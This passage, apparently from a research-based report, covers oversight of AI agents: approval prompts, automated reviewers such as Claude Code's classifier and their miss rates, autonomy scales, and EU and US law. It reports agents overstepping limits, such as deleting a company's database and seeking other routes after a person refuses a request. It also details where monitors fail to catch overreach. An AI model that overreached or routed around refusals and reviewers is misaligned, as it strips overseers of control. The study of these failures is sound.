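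The extra refusals matter when unsafe requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment, replacing the short description with the fullest prompt would stop about three more unsafe actions and block about 58 more safe ones. That may be a good trade for payments or deletions in a live system, but not for edits to a draft.

People also need a reason to look closely. One participant in the experiment with silent defects said the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to need much effort. None of these experiments compared real stakes with artificial ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. Real stakes aren't enough to ensure close review, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey were describing their own work. But an approval prompt can at least make the stakes clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could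 recover from the action, so that a permanent deletion doesn't look routine.

Careful review takes time. At the median times above, reviewing 100 prompts a day would take about 27 minutes with short descriptions and 55 minutes with the fullest version. Reviewing finished work takes longer. Participants who resolved a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, versus 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. If an employer expects a clerk to clear a queue at the faster pace, better prompts won't help much.

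Finally, a refusal has to stop the action. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another path after a person denies a request, so the harness must block other routes to the same effect. Several people who used Magentic-UI also wanted to suggest alternatives as well as accept or reject the agent's proposals. The organisation must accept refusals too. Investigators at Michigan's unemployment agency examined individual fraud cases, but the agency's rules required them to average wages, so they could follow the rules carefully and still confirm a false accusation.

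## Using automated reviewers to check agents

People overlook dangerous commands among routine approval prompts, and few have time to read a run of several hundred steps. Developers also use an *automated reviewer*, a separate model that judges an agent's actions or runs. Some reviewers block dangerous actions before they take effect, so they must judge each step quickly, without knowing how the run will end. Others read a run to find where it went wrong, which helps people repair the damage or choose between several attempts. A model can be good at one of these jobs and poor at the other.

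### Two stages of review in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (here, a language model that allows or blocks each action) replaces most approval prompts. Harmless actions such as reading a file skip the review. So do edits inside the project folder, which users can normally inspect and reverse. Anthropic describes two stages for the rest:

1. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
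2. If the filter blocks an action, the model looks at the same material again, reasons about it at length and can overrule the block.

Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage rarely runs. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and prompts a person for input. If nobody is available, it ends the run.

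In March 2026 Anthropic published results for 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Both stages | 0.4 percent | 17 percent |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

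Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. At these rates, the two stages together would stop about 8 of the 10 and block about 40 harmless actions, so only one block in six would be justified. The filter alone would stop about 9 dangerous actions and block about 850 harmless ones. An agent usually needs only one retry after a false block, so 40 of them would be a minor inconvenience. The two dangerous actions that get through could still do serious damage, so narrow permissions and independent backups remain necessary.

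### Why the miss rates differ so much

Anthropic reported a better result in August. The classifier blocked 89 percent of planted dangerous commands (937 of 1,053) in the study where human testers caught 13.6 percent, and it did not get worse as sessions grew longer.

Chance could explain part of the improvement since March. The March test had only 52 actions, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic had also been revising the classifier. But the two tests posed different problems: the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the March actions came from agents trying to help, so the classifier had to determine what the user had agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed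 code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Auto mode did far worse in a test built entirely around unclear permission. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the limits on the agent were not. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions that went too far, including some of kinds that the classifier does not review. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3 percent of those that went too far and blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to their unusual tasks and do not dispute Anthropic's figures. They tested an early version in April, so the current classifier may do better. Still, a company whose staff give vague instructions should not expect a miss rate as low as 11 or 17 percent.

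Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The comparison was not randomized, so people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so a difference in how often each kind gets flagged could reverse the comparison. If the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions.

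Other developers' figures can be hard to compare with these. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the reviewer in Cursor, the programming tool that PocketOS was using when it lost its database. The reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines, and about 7 percent of chats have at least one interruption. These figures show how often the reviewer interrupts work, but not how many dangerous actions it misses.

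### Judging what a command does

A reviewer that reads only a command may lack the information it needs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes a project's temporary files and rebuilds the project. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes. The same command removes only temporary files in one project, but removes the source code and its history in another project with a faulty settings file.

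Cursor's reviewer can open such files before deciding. Wu, Chen and colleagues went further and built CAPER, which runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records what changes. A separate model compares a short report of these changes with the user's request. If the model approves, the harness keeps the result. Otherwise, the harness restores the sandbox to its earlier state and tells the agent why.

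To test this, the researchers made 102 tasks in which a project's own tool would destroy a file that the user had not mentioned. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any review, 71.6 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The results with review depended on what the reviewing model received:

| Information besides the conversation and command | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
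|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 percent | 61.8 percent |
| A model's prediction of the effects | 3.9 percent | 61.8 percent |
| The observed effects | 7.8 percent | 1.0 percent |

Observing the effects of commands let the reviewer tell dangerous ones from safe ones, whereas without that information it prevented harm largely by treating every command as suspicious.

The researchers designed these tasks around harm that cannot be detected from a command's text alone, so the tasks favour CAPER. Its advantage was smaller on 682 tasks from another research group. Harm occurred in 6.7 percent of those tasks with CAPER, at least 14.8 percent with each of six existing systems, and 19.7 percent without review. The comparison included Claude Code's auto mode, but with another company's model as the classifier, so the result does not measure the error rate of Anthropic's product.

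Trying an action first works only if the harness can undo it. A shop cannot take back a refusal email, so it could instead have software work out the effects before sending and show the reviewer details such as the recipient, the decision and the delivery date from the courier's record.

### Finding the first mistake in a run

Repairing a failed run requires knowing where it went wrong. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in runs that human annotators had labelled. The best model named the exact step in 26.8 percent of the faulty software runs and 32.3 percent of the terminal ones. The models often came close. GPT-5.5, for example, named the exact step in 21.9 percent of the software runs and came within three steps in 48.7 percent.

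Shorter runs are easier to check. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), runs averaged between about 3 and 16 steps depending on the task, and the best of 20 models was right 65.8 percent of the time, including runs in which it correctly found no mistake. The models tended to label too many steps as correct.

Models were better at telling whether a run contained a mistake at all, but they raised many false alarms. In the software runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0 percent of the faulty ones, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 31.7 percent of the faulty runs.

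False alarms become a bigger problem when failures are rare. About half of the software runs in this test were faulty, and the published figures imply that GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged about 55 percent of the correct ones. If only 50 of a company's 1,000 similar runs were faulty, the model would flag 41 of those 50 and about 520 correct runs. Only about one in 14 flagged runs would be faulty. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) therefore recommends using such monitors to decide which runs people should check first, not as a substitute for checking.

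### Training a small model to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues trained a model called Scout to do this job. Scout has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), far fewer than the leading models. It first learned from written explanations of why each step in a run was right or wrong. It then analysed runs by itself and received a reward when its verdicts matched the labels.

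The reward had to discourage the model from approving every step, which can look accurate because most steps are correct. Let *R*c be the share of correct steps that the model labels correct and *R*i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Approving every step gives *R*c = 1 and *R*i = 0. Averaging the two would give a fairly good score of 0.5, even though the model caught no mistakes. The researchers multiplied them instead, so approving every step scores 0, as does calling every step wrong. They also gave a smaller reward for correctly judging whether the run contained any mistake.

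Scout located the first mistake in software and terminal runs more accurately than the leading models did. It could also locate first mistakes in biological data analysis, which was not part of its training. The comparison used leading models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Scout's results suggest that training a model for this specific task can matter more than its size.

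### Choosing among several attempts

A reviewer can also improve results by scoring several attempts at the same task so that the harness can keep the best one. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, choosing with Scout raised the success rate from 81.8 to 90.2 percent, a gain of about seven tasks. Choosing with the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 84.3 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash gave 80.9 percent, slightly worse than relying on a single attempt. Scout's gain was smaller on software tasks, from 75.6 to 78.0 percent.

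An automated reviewer that chooses among several attempts cannot help if all of them are wrong, and it may miss a good one. In an experiment with eight attempts per task, Fan and colleagues found that the best selection method succeeded on 64.2 percent of tasks, while a reviewer that always picked a correct attempt when there was one would have reached 77.4 percent.

The attempts also have to be free of lasting effects and independent of each other. A shop could have an agent draft five versions of a refund decision, but it would have to choose the best one before any were sent. If all five drafts relied on the same misread delivery date, even the best would be wrong.

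### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

Human labels are an imperfect test of whether a reviewer has found the decisive mistake in a run. People can disagree about which mistake was decisive, and labels can follow a pattern that lets a reviewer score well without understanding the run. In the collections of labelled failures that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always named the last step matched the label 67 to 96 percent of the time. That rule would not work on Rahman and colleagues' data, where the first mistakes are spread across many positions.

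Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested diagnoses by acting on them. Their agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock records for a simulated online shop. After a failed run, a reviewing model chose one step and proposed a different action for it. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. They did this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. The score is

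causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

In one run, an agent paid the right refunds but sent the customer an incomplete email. After one reviewer corrected the email, the agent succeeded five times out of five, compared with one out of five with its own email. The causal repair, which is the change in success rate, was therefore 80 percentage points. Another reviewer instead changed the amount of the last refund. The agent then never succeeded, although it had succeeded three times out of five from the same point without the change, so the causal repair was −60 points.

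The researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures. The best score was 51.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 40 to 63), and no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair. Some runs may contain several independent mistakes, which no single action can fix.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

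Canale and Soulis also had models supervise runs as they unfolded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run. The researchers mixed in 25 runs that were going to succeed and did not tell the supervisor which runs would fail. Four models did both jobs on the same 62 failures:

| Model | Causal repair after the failure | Causal repair during the run |
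|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 points | 45.5 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 points | 30.6 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 points | 32.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 points | 35.5 points |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's drop was too large to put down to chance. When it intervened during a run, it usually made the agent read a document or an order, often early on, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. A company that picked a supervisor for how well it explained past failures could therefore pick a poor one.

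The supervisors, including a fifth model, each intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so most of their shortfall came from choosing an unhelpful action or moment rather than from failing to intervene. They also intervened in between 1 and 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded. These false alarms did little harm in the simulated shop, where the agent usually finished the task anyway, but an unnecessary refund or email could matter more with real customers.

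All the failures came from small models in one simulated business, and the researchers kept only failures that the agent repeated reliably. Occasional mistakes by stronger agents may be harder to catch.

### When the agent and the reviewer share an error

A second model adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose half of an agent's mistakes come from confusing records, and the reviewer misses 90 percent of these because the records mislead it too. Even if it misses only 10 percent of the other mistakes, it misses half of the total. In the refund case, a reviewer that received only the agent's reasoning would read that the parcel arrived on 2 March and conclude that the refusal was correct.

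One remedy is to withhold the agent's account of its work from the reviewer. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps the agent's arguments from influencing the classifier's decision. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. But withholding them also means the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

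Letting an agent review its own work is riskier than using a separate reviewer. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested a system that shows an agent which files its command changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. Of their 102 dangerous tasks, 35.3 percent still ended in harm, compared with 7.8 percent when a separate model judged the effects before the harness accepted them. The timing of the review also differed, so not all of the gap can be attributed to self-review.

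The reviewer can be the same model as the agent, though. In *ReplayRCA*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failing runs. As a supervisor, the same model raised the success rate on the 62 runs by 43.5 points. Repairing every failure by the other agents would account for only 34 points, so it must have repaired some failures by copies of itself. A fresh look with instructions to find mistakes can evidently help, at least when the supervisor reasons at length before each decision, as this one did.

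Even very different reviewers can make correlated errors. In Anthropic's August study, human testers caught 15 percent of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed. Some commands were apparently harder for both. Blocking every command that either caught would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

Agreement among reviewers doesn't prove them right either. Canale and Soulis found only a loose relation between how often a model chose the same step as the others and how well it repaired failures (a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

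### Who checks the reviewer

A reviewer's false alarms are easier to find than its misses. The agent has to change course when the reviewer blocks a harmless action, and the user may complain, but a dangerous action that the reviewer allows may go unnoticed.

Checking a random sample of allowed actions is a slow way to find misses. In the earlier example, the classifier allowed about 9,950 actions, of which about two were dangerous. A random sample of 500 would have about a one in ten chance of including at least one of them. Testing the reviewer with planted dangerous actions is much faster, and pairing each with a nearly identical safe action shows whether the reviewer can tell them apart or just blocks a lot.

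A reviewer should also give the same action the same verdict each time. Gomes and McPeak ran their test cases repeatedly to find cases that the reviewer sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked. This inconsistency usually meant that the reviewer's instructions were unclear. When they changed the rules, they had to relabel the test cases because the old labels no longer matched what the reviewer was supposed to do.

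Those labels can also carry a model's errors. The annotators for *AgentProcessBench* saw three models' verdicts while they worked. To check whether this biased them, Fan and colleagues had other people label 100 of the runs without seeing the verdicts. The new labels matched the originals on 84 percent of steps, while the original annotators agreed with each other on 89 percent. The verdicts may have influenced the original labels, but probably not by much.

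Outside testers can look for weaknesses the developer has not thought of. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test its classifier. After Anthropic revised the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The revised version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught, which Anthropic would not have found by retesting only the old failures.

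## Deciding how much a system may do, and what the law requires of overseers

No human or automated reviewer catches every mistake, so an organisation also has to decide which steps a system may take without review. That decision is itself a form of oversight. If a shop lets an agent draft refusals but gives it no means of sending them, the agent cannot send a wrong one by itself, even if staff read approval prompts carelessly.

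### Scales of autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's scales back to ten levels of automation that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. Each level describes how a person and a computer share a decision. At the lowest, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level up, it carries out the action unless the person objects within a set time. At the highest, the computer decides and acts regardless of the person.

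Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role over a whole task. In the refund case, they might look like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens to the refund request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk works through the case and asks the agent to look things up |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over any part |
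| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the clerk for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the clerk can only read the log or shut it off |

The older scale suits a single decision, such as whether to open a valve. Feng and colleagues' scale also covers who plans the work and who can change the plan, which matter more in a run of 50 steps. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so the same model with the same tools could work at any of the five levels.

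An agent's autonomy is also separate from what its tools let it do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can safely run all day without supervision. A company can therefore make an agent safer by removing tools as well as by adding approval steps.

A level describes the role designers intended for the user, which may not match what the user does. Someone at level 4 who approves every request without reading it gives the agent nearly the freedom of level 5. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem. They also note that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

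One proposal is for an outside body to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. Testers would let the agent attempt tasks alone, then add more and more help until it succeeded often enough. But this test partly measures ability. An unreliable agent that never asks permission would fail the first round, so testers might place it at a lower level even though nothing stops it from acting alone.

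### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule can help to decide whether a person should check a particular step. Let *G* be what the organisation gains by removing the check, *q* the chance that removing it lets through an error nobody catches in time, and *C* the cost of such an error. The organisation should remove the check if

*G* > *q* × *C*.

Suppose a clerk's check costs $1 in working time, the agent gets 1 percent of cases wrong, and a wrong decision that nobody catches in time costs $150. Every night, software compares the day's cases with the courier's records and finds nine out of ten mistakes.

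- Reversible step: the agent changes the status of a case, and nobody acts on the change until the next day. The nightly comparison leaves 0.1 percent of cases wrong, so the expected loss is 0.001 × $150, or 15 cents. Correcting the other mistakes adds a few cents. The shop should remove the clerk's check.
- Irreversible step: the agent emails the decision to the customer at once. The nightly comparison now comes too late, so the expected loss is 0.01 × $150, or $1.50. The shop should keep the check.

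The second result assumes that the clerk catches every mistake. The check is worth its $1 only if the clerk catches at least two-thirds of them. In Anthropic's test, people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. At that rate, the clerk's $1 check would save about 20 cents per case. The shop would do better to run the courier comparison before the email goes out, which would cut the expected loss to 15 cents without involving the clerk.

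The rule is much less useful for rare disasters. If a step saves $1 but could destroy a database worth $1 million, *q* must be below one in a million. To show that with 95 percent confidence, the company would need about three million trials without a failure. For such a step, withholding the permission or making the action reversible is more practical than estimating the risk.

An organisation may also leave out other people's losses. The shop saves the clerk's time, but the customer loses the refund and the hours spent arguing about it. If the shop counts only its own losses, it will remove too many checks, which is one reason to regulate.

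### Should AI only give advice?

Some researchers want advanced AI only to give advice. In a 2012 essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished *tool AI* from agents. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then shows the result to a person, along with the reasoning and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans a route but leaves the driving to the user. He argued that people worried about dangerous AI had neglected tool AI.

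The most serious difficulty is that advice people follow out of habit has much the same effect as a decision. A driver in an unfamiliar city usually turns where the map indicates, and a clerk with 200 cases to clear may accept every proposed refusal. Being able to reject a proposal protects against obviously absurd ones, but experiments on automation bias show that it does little against plausible mistakes. Karnofsky's tool would at least display its reasoning, which helps when the reasoning is quick to check.

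The writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that companies using agents would outcompete those using tools because waiting for a person is slow and expensive. Agents would also become more intelligent, because they could choose what to look up, which experiments to run and how to use computing time. The spread of agents since then supports the economic part of this prediction, as does the dermatology experiment in which physicians with an AI adviser did worse than the adviser alone.

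Companies will prefer agents, but that does not mean they should, especially when mistakes harm people outside the company. Developers can let an agent learn by acting in a simulated environment, then require it to seek approval before acting in the real one. Speed also matters less where errors are serious and feedback comes late, as in medicine or benefits decisions.

Bengio and colleagues revived the advisory idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They fear that capable agents could acquire goals of their own, including self-preservation, and deceive people to achieve those goals. Their alternative, *Scientist AI*, would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect uncertainty about the theories. Besides helping with research, it could serve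 as a guardrail for agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if the chance is too high.

A system without goals can still become part of one that pursues them. A harness could repeatedly ask Scientist AI which action would most likely achieve some aim, take that action and report the result back. The proposal therefore needs controls on how people use the system as well as how developers build it. If used as a guardrail, the system would also need a strict limit on the chance of harm it allows for each action. If 1,000 actions each carried an independent 0.1 percent chance of harm, all would pass a limit of 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one harmful result would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A guardrail could also make the same factual errors as the agent it checks, though Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with dangerous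 goals.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, accept AI agents but want people to keep some control over them. They examined how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and efficiency. More autonomy could bring benefits such as efficiency, but it increased the risks to safety, security and privacy. They found no clear benefit in removing human control entirely. As a warning, they cite a 1980 false alarm in which US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

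That incident supports the case for independent evidence at least as much as the case for human control, since a person looking only at the faulty system would have seen the same missiles reported. The analysis of values also rests on published claims about agents and does not measure how often agents cause harm. Feng and colleagues say full autonomy may be reasonable when information is so complex that people would introduce more errors than they remove, or when the agent works in a closed environment where its mistakes cannot affect anything outside.

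The scope of such a ban would depend on the definition of full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as able to write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, but their table of levels requires only that the model create and run new code. Many programming agents already meet the table's definition, even those that ask permission before every command. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. A rule based on the user's role would be easier to apply to a product that both writes code and asks permission.

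### When advice counts as a decision in European law

European law has already dealt with advice that people follow almost automatically. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to the law firm TLT, the article prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows them. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

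An organisation might try to avoid the prohibition by having an employee confirm each result. The EU's highest court considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision because the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

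Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law forum, points out that the court relied on the German court's description of lenders' practice, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The score's legal status thus depended on how lenders used it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke it.

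The court gave no figure for how often a lender must follow a score before the score counts as a decision. A regulator also can't tell from a high rate of agreement alone whether a loan officer is reviewing the scores carefully. If a system is right in 97 of 100 cases, a careful officer who corrects its three mistakes will agree with it as often as a careless one who overrides three cases at random. To tell them apart, the regulator would have to look at which cases each officer overrode, or include some wrong scores and see whether the officers catch the errors.

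The European Commission, the EU's executive, has proposed rewording Article 22 so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member states appeared to have dropped that change from a compromise text by March. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that member states agreed their position on the wider package in October and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

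### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Shop refunds and routine programming are not on the list, so many of the agents described so far fall outside these rules.

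Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
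- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, also requires oversight to match the system's risks, context and "level of autonomy", but it sets no scale. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

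A stop button may be of little use if the system finishes before anyone reacts, and an overseer who can reverse an output still cannot unsend an email. The words "in a safe state" could therefore matter most for agents. Suppose an agent stops after taking a customer's payment but before ordering the goods. The stop is safe only if the harness can complete the order or return the money.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement too. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal difficulties it creates. The provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but doesn't have to show that they resist it. A provider could put a warning in the manual and claim to have complied, but the warning might not prevent errors. The doctors who missed planted errors after 20 hours of training in AI already knew that such systems make mistakes.

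Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Authority would have mattered in Michigan, where investigators had to follow the agency's own faulty method. Support could include enough time, since an overseer with ten seconds per case can make little use of the other powers.

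None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so organisations now only have to help staff develop that understanding.

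The two articles treat a human reviewer very differently:

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person | High-risk systems, including those that only advise |
| What it does | Prohibits them, with exceptions | Requires a design that people can oversee |
| Effect of adding a reviewer | Can take the decision outside the prohibition, if the reviewer has real influence | Does not remove the duties |
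| When it applies | Since May 2018 | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 confirm that human involvement does not stop a system from being high-risk. This removes one incentive to appoint a reviewer who only rubber-stamps the system's output. The incentive remains under Article 22 of the GDPR, although the SCHUFA ruling has made doing so riskier.

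### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green's argument runs as follows:

1. An agency wants to use an algorithm that may be inaccurate or unfair.
2. The rules allow it on condition that a person oversees the results.
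3. Research shows that people cannot reliably do what the rules expect, such as spotting wrong recommendations and overriding only those.
4. The oversight therefore fails to fix the algorithm's faults, but it makes the algorithm look safe enough to use. It also lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to the overseer.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could refuse approval.

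Mitchell and colleagues (2026) make a related point about agents: governance frameworks list what overseers should be able to do but contain little about whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision.

The evidence for the third step is strong but not uniform. In several experiments, people missed most planted errors or dangerous commands. But the Swedish mammography trial suggests that oversight can work when experts follow a well-designed procedure. This result supports Green's demand for evidence more than the conclusion that human oversight is futile.

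There is also a good case for keeping oversight rules while adding Green's safeguards. Without such rules, an agency could lawfully leave everything to the software. In Michigan, fewer fraud findings were wrong when an investigator had been involved, so even a flawed human check may have spared some people a false accusation. A named official also gives people someone to explain their circumstances to.

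Institutional review can also fail. The Ombudsman who examined Robodebt relied on what officials told him. His review would have been more likely to succeed if he had tested the method on real cases, for instance by checking averaged incomes against payslips. Green's proposal therefore depends on what evidence reviewers can obtain independently of the agency.

### Who takes the blame

When oversight fails, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine, even when that person had limited control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of the same name. The person takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

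One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish also considered how automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them in an emergency.

Criminal law can have the same effect. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors concluded that Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a video on a phone, so there was a basis for blaming the driver. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against this kind of inattention.

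Elish's argument is a reason to ask who could have prevented the harm and how hard that would have been, though it does not excuse every operator. When the agent deleted PocketOS's database, one company had left a powerful token in a file, another had built the harness, and a third had allowed immediate deletion. With an approval prompt, a tired programmer could also have stopped the deletion, but the three companies would have been just as able to prevent it.

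The law on agents is still developing, but several rules make it hard for a company to blame its software:

- In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot about a discount. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This was a small claim over an answer, and it does not bind other courts.
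- A California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars those who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that it caused the harm at all, or that they could have foreseen it.
- Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) is voluntary guidance. It holds organisations accountable for their agents and recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.
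- The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The EU directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses such as a wrongly refused loan. California's law removes one defense but doesn't settle how a developer, the maker of a harness and a customer should share the cost. In the refund case, the shop would owe the customer the money whether a clerk or an agent had misread the date. Whether the shop could recover any of its loss would depend largely on its contract with the software vendor.
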